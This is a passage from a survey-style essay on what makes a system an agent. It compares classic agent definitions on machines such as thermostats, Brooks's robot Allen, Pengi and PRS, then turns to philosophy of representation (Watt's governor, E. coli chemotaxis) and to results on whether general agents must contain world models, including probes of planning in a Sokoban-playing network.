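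People are not goal-governed in everything they do, either. Learner drivers decide to stop at a red light, but experienced drivers stop automatically, and the original purpose stays in the background until something like an ambulance siren behind them makes them decide again. Someone who intends to open a door does not intend each bend of the fingers. A machine can likewise be goal-governed in one respect and goal-serving in another.

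### Five machines under six standards

The table applies these standards to five machines. Its classifications are inferences from the definitions, except that Franklin and Graesser classify the thermostat themselves. The table leaves out the social ability condition, which would exclude at least the first four machines.

| Standard | What it turns on | Thermostat | Allen, lowest layer only | Allen, all three layers | Pengi | PRS |
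|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Sensing and acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Goal, which may come from a designer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Initiative | No | No | Yes | Yes, on the lenient reading | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, simplest description | Belief, together with desire | No | No | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
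| Castelfranchi | Goal that the system represents | Only if it stores a target | No | Yes, when exploring | No | Yes |
| Vere and Bickmore | Choice by planning, and language | No | No | No | No | No |

Whether a thermostat meets Castelfranchi's standard depends on how it works. The thermostat in Wooldridge's textbook receives only "too cold" or "temperature OK", so whoever built the sensor has already made the comparison, and the device merely serves a goal. A thermostat with a stored target compares that target with the room temperature and acts on the difference. Castelfranchi calls internal goals "set-points", the engineer's term for such a target. He also calls them psychological and might refuse to apply that word to a thermostat, but he would then need a condition besides the comparison to exclude it.

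The robot Allen shows initiative only when it has its exploring layer, which makes it set off unprompted. With its lowest layer alone, it waits until somebody comes near. The exploring layer also steers by a stored heading, so a goal governs Allen's exploring, whereas its avoidance of people serves a goal without being governed by one.

The verdict is unclear because it depends on whether we attribute beliefs to Allen. When Allen's estimate of its path is wrong, we could say the robot falsely believes it is on course. But "add up the pushes, add the heading, correct for drift" is also a short description, and it predicts the robot's movements more precisely. As with Herbert, the verdict depends on how much detail we want to predict.

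Franklin and Graesser say that each layer of the subsumption robot Herbert is an agent, because each layer senses and acts to perform its own task. If the same were true of every subsumption robot, Allen, which has three layers, would be three agents as well as one. That reason fits Allen's avoidance layer better than the two above it, which can move the robot only by changing signals in the layers below.

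Pengi goes after bees without waiting for them to attack, which counts as initiative if only behaviour matters. On the stricter reading, it also matters whether its moves depend on its markers as well as the current picture of the game. Its wiring is intricate enough that the simplest way to predict what it will do is probably to say that "it wants to kill that bee and has noticed a block it can use".

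Pengi fails Castelfranchi's test because it stores which bee it is targeting but not its aim of killing the bee, so it has no stored goal to compare with the state of the game. Pengi can switch targets by moving its marker, but it would have to be rewired to pursue a different aim. By this standard, a household thermostat with a dial may be more of an agent than a program that plays a fast video game. Whether a system is goal-governed or goal-serving therefore doesn't depend on how capable it is or how close it comes to deliberating.

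PRS has explicit beliefs and goals, takes initiative, and chooses among procedures, so it meets every standard except Vere and Bickmore's, which it fails because it cannot hold a conversation in English.

### The old classes in recent surveys

The agent classes of the 1990s are still in use. Botti argues that "agentic AI" is largely a new label for what researchers have long called intelligent agents, and that developers who ignore the older work may repeat it. He defends the old vocabulary in general but takes the reactive class as given. He writes that properties such as proactivity distinguish an intelligent agent from a program that acts in a predefined way, but he also lists reactive agents, which follow condition-action rules and have no explicit goals, as the simplest kind of agent. Wooldridge and Jennings's survey contained the same tension thirty years earlier, and Botti does not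 try to resolve it.

Botti also says that a reactive agent ignores its past percepts, and gives Brooks's subsumption architecture as an example. This conflates purely reactive systems with reactive architectures, since Brooks's robot Allen used that architecture and kept track of where it had been. Such descriptions seem to pass from one survey to the next. In Brooks's design, higher layers override signals in lower ones, but Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that lower layers have precedence over higher ones, and Botti writes that low-level behaviours can override high-level ones.

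Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, name deliberative, reactive and hybrid as three common kinds of architecture. They cite Wooldridge and Jennings and three later works, but don't argue for the division either. Following the 1995 survey, they describe a reactive architecture as one with no symbolic world model and no complex symbolic reasoning. They also say that reactive agents have no internal representations of their environment. The second claim is much stronger, and Brooks's group had already built a counterexample in Toto, the robot with a map.

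The three classes play only a small part in Lassiter and Bent's own scheme, which rates systems on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, by which they mean consistency across memory, context and intent. A purely reactive robot could score well on autonomy but would score badly on temporal coherence because it has no memory. Such a scale lets us rate the robot as less of an agent without deciding whether it is one.

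### Whether the choice of definition matters

The best argument that the choice of definition is only terminological is that two people can agree about every detail of how the robot Allen works and still disagree about whether it is an agent, and no experiment on the robot would resolve their disagreement. Russell and Norvig held a similar view. Franklin and Graesser quote them as calling the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". *Agents Situated in Environments* likewise treats purpose as a modelling assumption. It may be appropriate to model a drug-sniffing dog as having purposes and another dog as just part of the surroundings.

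Wooldridge and Jennings thought it hardly mattered if people building useful applications disagreed about details of terminology, but they worried that "agent" would become a "noise" term unless people discussed its meaning.

The conditions inside the definitions, such as being governed by a goal or only serving one, support different predictions. If a goal governs a machine, changing the goal should change what the machine does, as when raising the target on a thermostat turns on the heating. Nobody could make Pengi protect the bees in this way, because it has no stored goal to change. If a machine only serves a goal, we can expect it to keep doing so only in the kinds of situation its designer prepared it for. The two conditions also support different explanations. The goal of killing bees explains why Agre and Chapman wired Pengi as they did, but it explains the penguin's kicking a block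 only through that wiring. Castelfranchi thinks psychologists often miss this distinction and read an intention into any behaviour that has a clear purpose.

People also form expectations from the word "agent", which companies define differently. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which a thermostat arguably satisfies. Anthropic's definition requires a large language model that directs its own processes and tool use, so it excludes every machine in the table. Lassiter and Bent argue that such differences affect what users expect of a system and how much they trust it. They cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, in which some users of AI agents misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give instructions because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do. This shows that wrong expectations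 cause trouble, but the users might have been just as confused if every company had used the same definition.

Whether to call a machine an "agent" is largely a matter of convention, but whether it stores a goal, takes the initiative or compares alternatives is not. Calling Allen an agent tells us little about what it will do unless we know which of these properties is meant. Castelfranchi's definition stipulates that an agent must represent its goals, but showing that a system without such representations can't act would require an account of what it is to act for a goal.

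## Agency without representation in philosophy and cognitive science

The classic philosophical account of acting for a goal, which Donald Davidson gave in 1963, requires representations. An agent acts intentionally when it acts for a reason, meaning that a desire and a belief both cause its action and make sense of it. For example, a cook adds spice to a stew because he wants it to taste better and believes the spice will improve it. If someone bumps his arm and the spice falls in, the stew ends up the same, but the cook has not acted.

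In *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, Schlosser explains that Davidson's cook doesn't have to deliberate before adding spice. He need only have attitudes from which he could have reasoned that adding it was a good idea. Schlosser also reports that most philosophers have since given up part of this account. Following Michael Bratman's work of 1987, they hold that intentions are more than desires and beliefs, because an intention commits a person to a plan in a way that a passing desire does not. Desires, beliefs and intentions are all about something, so on either version a system with no representations cannot act intentionally, however well it performs.

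One way to defend calling a purely reactive system an agent is to argue that intelligent behaviour does not need representations, as cognitive scientists tried to do in the 1990s. Another is to define agency without mentioning beliefs and desires, as philosophers interested in biology later tried to do.

### Watt's governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the mind may work less like a computer than like a steam engine's centrifugal governor. James Watt's governor kept the engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed as the workload and boiler pressure changed. The flywheel drove an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the flywheel sped up, the balls swung outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When the flywheel slowed down, the arms dropped and the valve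 opened.

Van Gelder describes the arms with one equation:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, θ′ is how fast that angle is changing, and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n is the gearing, so the spindle turns at nω. The arms have length l, g is the strength of gravity, and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term swings the arms out, the second pulls them down, and the third slows them. At a steady speed, the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, which is where cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). For arms half a metre long, this gives:

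| Spindle speed (turns per minute) | Angle at which the arms settle |
|---|---|
| 55 | 54° |
| 60 | 60° |
| 65 | 65° |

For contrast, van Gelder imagined a computational governor. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure and the valve setting needed, adjust the valve and start again. Each part would pass the next a number that stood for a speed or a pressure.

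Watt's governor has no such steps. Wheeler (1993), discussing an early draft of the argument in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, explains that the governor and the engine are coupled, meaning that each continuously affects how the other changes. The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the angle of the arms, acting through the valve, appears in the equation for the engine.

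Van Gelder concluded that nothing in the governor represents anything. Many people first think that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, and the philosopher William Bechtel defended that view in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). He thinks representation involves something represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that relies on that state.

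Van Gelder argued that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, but Bechtel replies that they still rely on the idea. A flywheel's speed cannot open a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into an angle that the linkage could use. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation. Bechtel agrees, but points out that the valve uses the angle and that Watt designed the device so that it would.

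Van Gelder also denied that the angle of the arms even correlates with the engine's speed while that speed is changing. If the spindle jumps from 60 to 65 turns a minute, the arms take time to rise and pass through 62 degrees on the way, which matches neither speed. Bechtel replied that a representation can be late or wrong. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which an alarm designed to detect radiation leaks represents a leak whenever it goes off, even if there has never been one.

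Van Gelder's last reason, which he considered the deepest, was that the angle and the speed determine each other at every moment. He thought this relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to describe. But Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something and also help to change it.

Bechtel's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but his standard for representation is easy to meet. In the robot that backs away from people, a wire carries information about how close something is, and the motor uses that information, as the designer intended. The wire is therefore a representation by his standard, and nobody who accepts that standard can deny that the robot is an agent on the ground that it lacks representations.

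Van Gelder's argument is stronger as a point about symbols and step-by-step computation. Bechtel quotes van Gelder and Robert Port as allowing that the states of a system like the governor can have representational status, as long as the rules for how the system changes apply to numbers and not to representations.

The governor also isn't purely reactive, because its arms respond with a delay. At 65 turns a minute, the arms may be at 62 degrees and rising or at 68 and falling, depending on what the engine did before.

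*Static-dynamic hybridity in dynamical models of cognition* notes that van Gelder offered the governor as a clue to how something might perform cognitive tasks without computing. He did not claim that the governor itself thinks. The computer scientist Randall Beer studied simulated agents that came closer than the governor to performing cognitive tasks.

### Catching circles

In an experiment Beer published in 2003, a simulated agent slides left and right along the floor while circles and diamonds fall towards it, one at a time. It has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Seven rays fan out from its body, and each gives a signal that depends on the object's distance along it. These signals feed a network of fourteen artificial neurons, two of which control the agent's movement.

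Beer used a program to set the strengths of the network's connections. It started with random strengths, scored the resulting agents, and made new agents by varying the best. The best agent it produced scored almost perfectly. It moved under the falling object, swept from side to side, and then either stayed there or moved away. When Beer swapped one shape for the other early in the fall, the agent responded to the new shape, but after a late swap it continued as if nothing had changed. He took this to mean that the agent told the shapes apart over a period of time rather than deciding at a single moment.

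Clancey had complained that Pengi's designers decided in advance that its game contained bees and blocks. Beer chose his agent's task and sensors, but nobody labelled the signals in its network. He explained the agent's behaviour with equations for the network, the body and the falling object together, without identifying a state that stood for "circle". This doesn't prove that no such state existed. By Bechtel's standard, any pattern in the network that carried information about the shape and was there to steer the agent would count as a representation.

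Beer's agent keeps internal state because its neurons take time to change. Eduardo Izquierdo-Torres and Ezequiel Di Paolo tested how much this matters in *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?* (2005). They gave simulated agents controllers with no internal state, and the agents could still evolve to tell objects apart. An agent's position depends on its earlier movements and affects what it senses next, so it can partly replace memory, as the rock in the gripper does for Steels's robots.

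### Absent things, abstract things and plans

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied to this line of argument in 1994, when van Gelder's paper was still circulating as a draft. In the passage that Schlosser quotes, they objected that problems like those solved by van Gelder's governor and Beer's simulated walking insects are "just not sufficiently 'representation-hungry'". They did not insist that the governor or the insects had representations. In each case, the surroundings supply a signal that can guide the action when it is needed.

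They named two kinds of problem that are different. One involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, such as next week's weather. The other involves things that belong together only at an abstract level. A stolen radio and a stolen ring may have no visible feature in common, so a detective collecting the stolen goods in a room cannot pick them out by how they look. Both kinds seem to require something inside the agent to stand in for what its senses do not supply. The same reply applies to Beer's later experiment, because the agent's sensors can detect the circle while the agent is telling the shapes apart.

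In 2014, Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin questioned whether even these problems require representations. They suggested that imagining an absent thing is re-enacting a past perception of it, and that perceiving does not involve representations either. For abstract cases, they accepted that many different stimuli must lead to one brain state, but denied that this alone makes the state a representation. Schlosser finds their account of imagining unclear, because direct perception seems to need its object to be present. He adds that people not only picture absent things but also reason about hypothetical situations.

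Schlosser's own example is planning a holiday. You decide now to go somewhere with beautiful beaches in April, fill in the details over the following weeks and carry out the plan later. He argues that explaining how you think about the future would not yet explain how you plan, because the thinking happens at one time, while a plan has to guide you as circumstances change.

He then considers how opponents of representation could explain it. They often appeal to affordances, opportunities for action that an agent perceives directly, but these explain only responses to what is present. Re-enacting your earlier deliberation would not explain it, since you can get up to catch a plane without going back over your reasons for travelling. Habit would not explain it either, because this may be your first such holiday.

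A more promising idea is that deciding means acquiring a disposition. If you decide to invite a friend to dinner when you next see her, perhaps you have only acquired a tendency to say certain words when she appears. Schlosser allows that this account may work for simple intentions. But a decision to go "somewhere with beautiful beaches" does not yet correspond to any particular action, so there is nothing definite for you to be disposed to do.

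This argument relies on the lack of a good alternative, and Schlosser presents it as a serious challenge rather than a proof. It also does not cover many cases of agency. He contrasts planning with skilled coping, such as driving or improvising jazz, in which people respond to their circumstances without planning. Some psychologists explain such skills with representations too, as stored movement programs that a pianist, for example, builds up through practice, but Schlosser thinks this only leaves two competing explanations, with neither shown to be better.

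Allen, the subsumption robot, mostly just copes with its immediate situation. But it keeps a stored heading while it detours around a person, so it has a little of what Schlosser says planning needs, a state that connects an earlier moment with later action. It could not hold a vague goal, such as going to a beach in April, and work out the details later.

### A bacterium and a robot

Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. On his view, a dog does not act intentionally when it digs up a bone. Many philosophers found this too strict, and some looked for a kind of agency that doesn't depend on beliefs.

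Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out three conditions in *Defining Agency* (2009):

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity, so that its boundary does not depend on an observer.
- Asymmetry: the system is a source of its interaction with the environment, and adjusts that interaction, where a stone in a river is only pushed about.
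- Normativity: the system regulates what it does according to norms of its own, so that things can go well or badly for the system itself.

Representation is not among these three conditions, and the bacterium *Escherichia coli* seems to meet all of them. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a largely random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of a chemical that attracts it is rising, so its runs towards the source last longer than its runs away, and it gradually drifts closer. It builds and repairs its own membrane, powers and adjusts its own swimming, and will die if it finds no food. Barandiaran and his co-authors count even much simpler cells as agents.

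Allen meets the second condition fairly well, because it drives its own motors and changes course. It fails the first, since nothing it does produces or maintains its parts, and its builders decided where it begins and ends. It probably fails the third too, because it has nothing at stake in a collision, even though the collision matters to Brooks, who has to mend the robot.

These conditions separate Allen from the bacterium for reasons unrelated to representation. Allen would not qualify even if Brooks had added a detailed world model and a planner, because it would still not build or maintain itself, and the bacterium would still qualify if biologists found no representations in it. The conditions don't rule out machines in principle, because the three authors say that the organisation they describe need not be alive.

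If a norm has to govern behaviour from inside, ordinary *E. coli* may meet the third condition only indirectly. In 1969, Julius Adler showed that the bacterium will swim towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. It responds to the state of its receptors, whether or not the chemical nourishes it. Evolution made these responses usually lead it to food, much as Brooks designed Allen so that its responses to sonar usually kept it from hitting furniture. Barandiaran and Di Paolo later worked with Matthew Egbert to model a bacterium whose swimming depends on how well its metabolism is working, which fits their condition better.

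Tyler Burge reached a similar conclusion about simple organisms with a different argument in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009). Harry Frankfurt had already contrasted a spider walking across the floor with a spider whose legs a boy moves with strings. The spider acts only in the first case, although we need not suppose it has reasons. Burge applies the idea to even simpler creatures. When a paramecium swims by beating its cilia in a coordinated way, the whole organism is doing something, but it isn't when a current carries it along.

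According to Burge, an organism can be an agent without representing anything. He thinks representation begins with perception, which requires the ability to keep track of something, such as an object's size or position, while the signals from the object keep changing. A paramecium lacks this ability, but he still counts it as a primitive agent.

It is less clear what Burge's account implies for Allen. When a paramecium bumps into something, it backs away, turns and sets off again, as a simple robot would. Allen's whole body also moves in a coordinated way when it retreats from a person. But Burge explains primitive agency by what behaviour does for an organism in its natural life, and Allen's behaviour serves purposes its designers gave it. If designed purposes are enough, there is little reason to count the paramecium as an agent but not the robot.

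### What the bacterium remembers

A bacterium that compares the present concentration with an earlier one is not purely reactive. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this comparison in *Salmonella* in 1972. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into water containing more of an attractant. The new concentration was uniform, so there was no gradient to detect, but for a while the bacteria swam almost without tumbling. Later measurements on *E. coli*, which swims in the same way, showed that a cell compares the concentration over roughly the last second with that over the three seconds before it.

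The cell's memory is chemical. When an attractant binds to the cell's receptors, it quickly weakens an internal signal that causes tumbling. Enzymes then slowly attach methyl groups to the receptors, which restores the signal to its usual strength. The number of methyl groups therefore lags behind the attractant concentration, as the arms of Watt's governor lag behind the engine's speed, and the cell's tumbling depends on the difference between the current concentration and the earlier one reflected in the methyl groups.

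*E. coli*'s way of finding food would not work without this memory. If the cells' rate of tumbling depended only on the present concentration, and we ignore the time that tumbles take, cells that started evenly spread through the water would never gather around the food. Suppose they all swim at the same speed, with their directions evenly mixed. Swimming keeps them evenly spread, because as many enter each region as leave it, and tumbling keeps their directions evenly mixed, however often it happens in a given place. Cells can gather around food without memory by a different method, though. Purely reactive cells that swam more slowly where there was more food would collect there, as cars do on a slow stretch of road.

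Whether the methyl groups represent anything depends on the standard. They are not symbols that can be combined, but they covary with the recent concentration, and the cell uses them. Unlike smoke, which only carries information about fire, they have a function, because evolution preserved them for what they do. They can also mislead the cell, as when Macnab and Koshland's bacteria swam on as though they were climbing a gradient.

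By Bechtel's standard, the bacterium has a representation, but it is harder to say what it represents. The methyl groups might stand for the amount of one particular chemical, the amount of food, or how good conditions were a moment ago, and the bacterium would swim the same way in each case. Müller calls this a major difficulty for any theory that derives what a state represents from its function. Burge would say that the bacterium has no representation. But neither he nor Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde need to settle this question to call the bacterium an agent. The question matters more on the belief-desire account, but even a state that stands for the recent concentration falls far short of a belief that could give the bacterium a reason to swim.

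### Requiring a world model

Some recent definitions of agency are still demanding. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) set three conditions that they call minimal. An agent must be able to build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability).

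Their example is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. Getting wet has a utility of −10 and exercise a utility of +5, and the chance of rain is 0.8. Walking is therefore worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is

(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3

and the agent should take the bus if that is worth more than −3. To make the comparison, the agent needs one copy of its world model in which it walks and another in which it takes the bus. Quantum physics does not allow anything to copy an unknown quantum state, which is one of their main reasons for concluding that a purely quantum system cannot be an agent.

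Neither the bacterium nor Allen meets these conditions, because neither compares the consequences of different actions. Adlam and colleagues want to describe what people do when they deliberate, and they accept that other fields may need other concepts of agency. They mention the biologist Michael Levin, who suggested in 2024 that even a memory can be an agent, since a traumatic memory can preserve itself even when the person tries to suppress it. They think such broad concepts can be useful in biology but are too far from deliberation for their purpose.

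They support their choice with experiments showing that people's sense of agency is strongest when they can choose between actions that lead to different outcomes. These experiments measure how people experience their own actions, so they can't show whether a bacterium, which may experience nothing, acts when it swims. They also cite philosophical theories of moral responsibility, but something, perhaps a dog, might be an agent without being responsible for what it does.

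Their case is stronger as an account of what complex tasks require. They reject a system that looks up the right action for each situation without deliberating because, as Ginsberg argued against Schoppers's universal plans, the lookup table would be far too large. They also cite recent proofs that systems able to pursue many goals must contain a world model. Both arguments concern systems that have to succeed across a wide range of tasks and environments. *E. coli* has to cope with far fewer, so whether it counts as an agent does not depend on whether these arguments are right.

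## Learned policies and proofs about world models, to 2026

The proofs that Adlam and colleagues cite address what a system contains, a question that machine learning reopened. Brooks, Agre and Chapman wired their machines by hand, so they knew what was in them. In reinforcement learning, designers supply a task and a reward, and a training program adjusts the numbers in a network until its actions earn more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each input or history of inputs. Researchers call the system model-free if it has no separate component that predicts the effects of its actions.

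A learned policy looks reactive from outside, since it takes in sensor readings and outputs an action. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, treat model-free reinforcement learning as a state-of-the-art way to build reactive agents, which they describe as having no model of the world. The design includes no such model, but training may still produce something in the network that predicts the results of actions if doing so helps to earn reward.

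The answer depends partly on what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators, programs that generate video, and models that predict observations and actions together. The main mathematical results concern only information about how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that success requires a model is older than these networks. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator, such as an airport control tower, that responds to events in a system, such as the movements of aircraft. Each event and the response to it together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning that they vary as little as possible.

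They proved that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each event. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could make its outcomes less varied by favouring the response whose outcome is already more common, so it was not optimal. The responses that an optimal regulator mixes must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. What remains is a function from the system's events S to the regulator's responses R:

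h : S → R

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's events. But a purely reactive system is also just a function from inputs to actions. A thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is too cold would count as a model of the room, though nothing in it predicts how fast the room will warm up. The function can even be constant, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. For example, a lamp that is always on keeps a room lit with or without sunlight, so it is an optimal regulator of whether the room is lit, and the theorem counts it as a model of the sun.

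Conant and Ashby recognized part of the problem. They remarked that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions, and they acknowledged that a needlessly complicated regulator could be optimal without being a model. Their theorem does not refute Brooks, because a robot could satisfy it without containing anything he said his robots lacked.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

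Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved a stronger result about what an agent must contain if it can achieve many different goals, including goals that take many steps. They define a world model as a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Anyone with these estimates can work out where a sequence of actions would probably lead, which is impossible with only a thermostat's rule.

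They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the agent observes the full state, never chooses at random, and receives its goal as an input.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in order, and a goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot may either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

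The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so an agent with δ = 0.5 may do half as well as a perfect one. Anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can then compute an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The possible error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that often fails must carry accurate information if it meets the condition for very deep goals. Rare events are an exception, because the estimated probability of a one-in-a-million event can be wrong by many times its true value. The agent therefore need not have learned anything about such an event.

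### A robot at a swing door

To recover the probabilities, an investigator offers the agent a choice between two goals and observes its first action. Suppose a robot moves between a corridor and a hospital ward, and has two actions, nudge and shove. In the corridor, a nudge gets it through the swing door into the ward with probability 0.7 and a shove with probability 0.4. If the action fails, the robot stays where it is. In the ward, either action takes it back to the corridor. The robot starts in the ward, and the investigator wants to infer the 0.7 from its choices.

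The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can start with a nudge and then get through the door at most k times in its next ten nudges in the corridor, or start with a shove and then get through more than k times in ten nudges there. Both first actions take the robot to the corridor, so the first action only commits it to one of the two options. A perfect agent chooses the option that is more likely to succeed.

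| k | Chance of getting through at most k times | Chance of getting through more than k times | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Shove |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Shove |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Nudge |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Nudge |

As the investigator raises k, the robot switches from shove to nudge at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. The investigator never has to watch the robot nudge the door. If δ is 0.5, the robot may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. This agrees with the theorem, which allows an error of about 0.2 for a goal of this depth. With a thousand nudges instead of ten, the largest possible error falls to about 0.02.

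The robot needs no memory to do this. Given the goal, it can take one fixed action whenever it is in the ward and nudge whenever it is in the corridor. If the goal counts as part of its current input, the robot is purely reactive, yet an observer can still infer the probability from its choices. The proof uses only goals of this form, so a lack of memory does not exempt a system from the theorem.

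Having only immediate goals does exempt it. Suppose the robot only has to be in a certain place at the next step. To get from the corridor into the ward, it must nudge, because 0.7 is more than 0.4. It would also nudge if the figures were 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01, so its choice shows which action is better but does not limit what either probability could be. Richens and colleagues proved that this holds in general for agents that are optimal only for immediate goals. If every action had the same chance of success, any choice would be optimal, whatever that chance was.

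The theorem does not apply to most of the machines of the 1980s, including Pengi, because they could not take new goals as inputs. Steels's explorers complete long journeys, but they only fetch rocks, so the theorem does not show that they contain a model.

### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A table that lists the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions. The investigator could recover the probabilities from it, but the table would make no predictions while it ran. It would contain information about the door much as Rosenschein's circuits contained information about the world, without any component that describes the door.

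They also tested the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals based on 600 trials, the average error fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, so the method can work more widely than the proof guarantees. However, each agent planned with an explicit model, which the recovery program could not access. This made the experiment a fair test of the program, but it is not evidence that model-free training produces a model.

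*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin between the two halves of every goal and reveal nothing. For agents that do not choose at random, Cifuentes also proved that the goals need to offer only two alternative sequences, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

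The theorem holds even if the agent cannot see which state it is in. Suppose the corridor and the ward look identical to the robot. After its first action, it can do as well as possible by acting at random, because it has no deadline and only the nudges it makes in the corridor count. The first action still has to be right, so the robot must have information about a door even though it cannot tell whether it has gone through it. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and explains that it depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states. If goals concern only what the agent observes, and everything looks the same, an optimal agent needs no information about the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

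Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model, and conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They have found a limit to his advice. The robot cannot tell by sensing the world whether to start with a nudge or a shove, because that depends on ten nudges it has not made yet. But the theorem does not require a central model or combinable symbols, and Brooks had come to accept partial models of the world.

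### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether training has given it a model or a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had no explicit world model, but it played better when it had extra time to compute, as a planner might. It kept an internal state, a set of numbers for each square of the grid, and updated it three times per move, so it was not purely reactive.

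Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They tested this with linear probes, which are very simple programs trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The probes predicted both directions far better from the network's state than similar probes did from the board. Each probe read only 32 numbers for a square, so it could do little computation itself.

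The decoded directions form paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles, the network starts on an obvious route that will not work, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later moves.

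The researchers then changed the plans to see whether the network's behaviour changed too. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, which the network normally solved by the short route. Along the short route, they added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the network's state, and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the direction that route took. They counted an attempt as successful if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns of similar strength from untrained probes.

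| Route they tried to change | Layer of the network | Success with trained probes | Success with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The player's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The player's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the decoded plans affect what the player does, although results varied widely among the untrained probes. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mostly on examples in which the network drops a bad route. The probes decode what the player is going to do, whereas a world model would have to predict what would happen if the player did something else.

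In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to finding such a model in a similar Sokoban network. They found that the network extends a path through connections that encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and removes its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

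Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a network that normally passes its input through a series of layers once and keeps nothing for the next move. If this is right, even a purely reactive system can plan. It would do a lot of computation within one move, working out a plan from the current board, then act on the plan, discard it and start again at the next move. So far the evidence comes from small grid games, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

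### Decoding a model, using it and needing it

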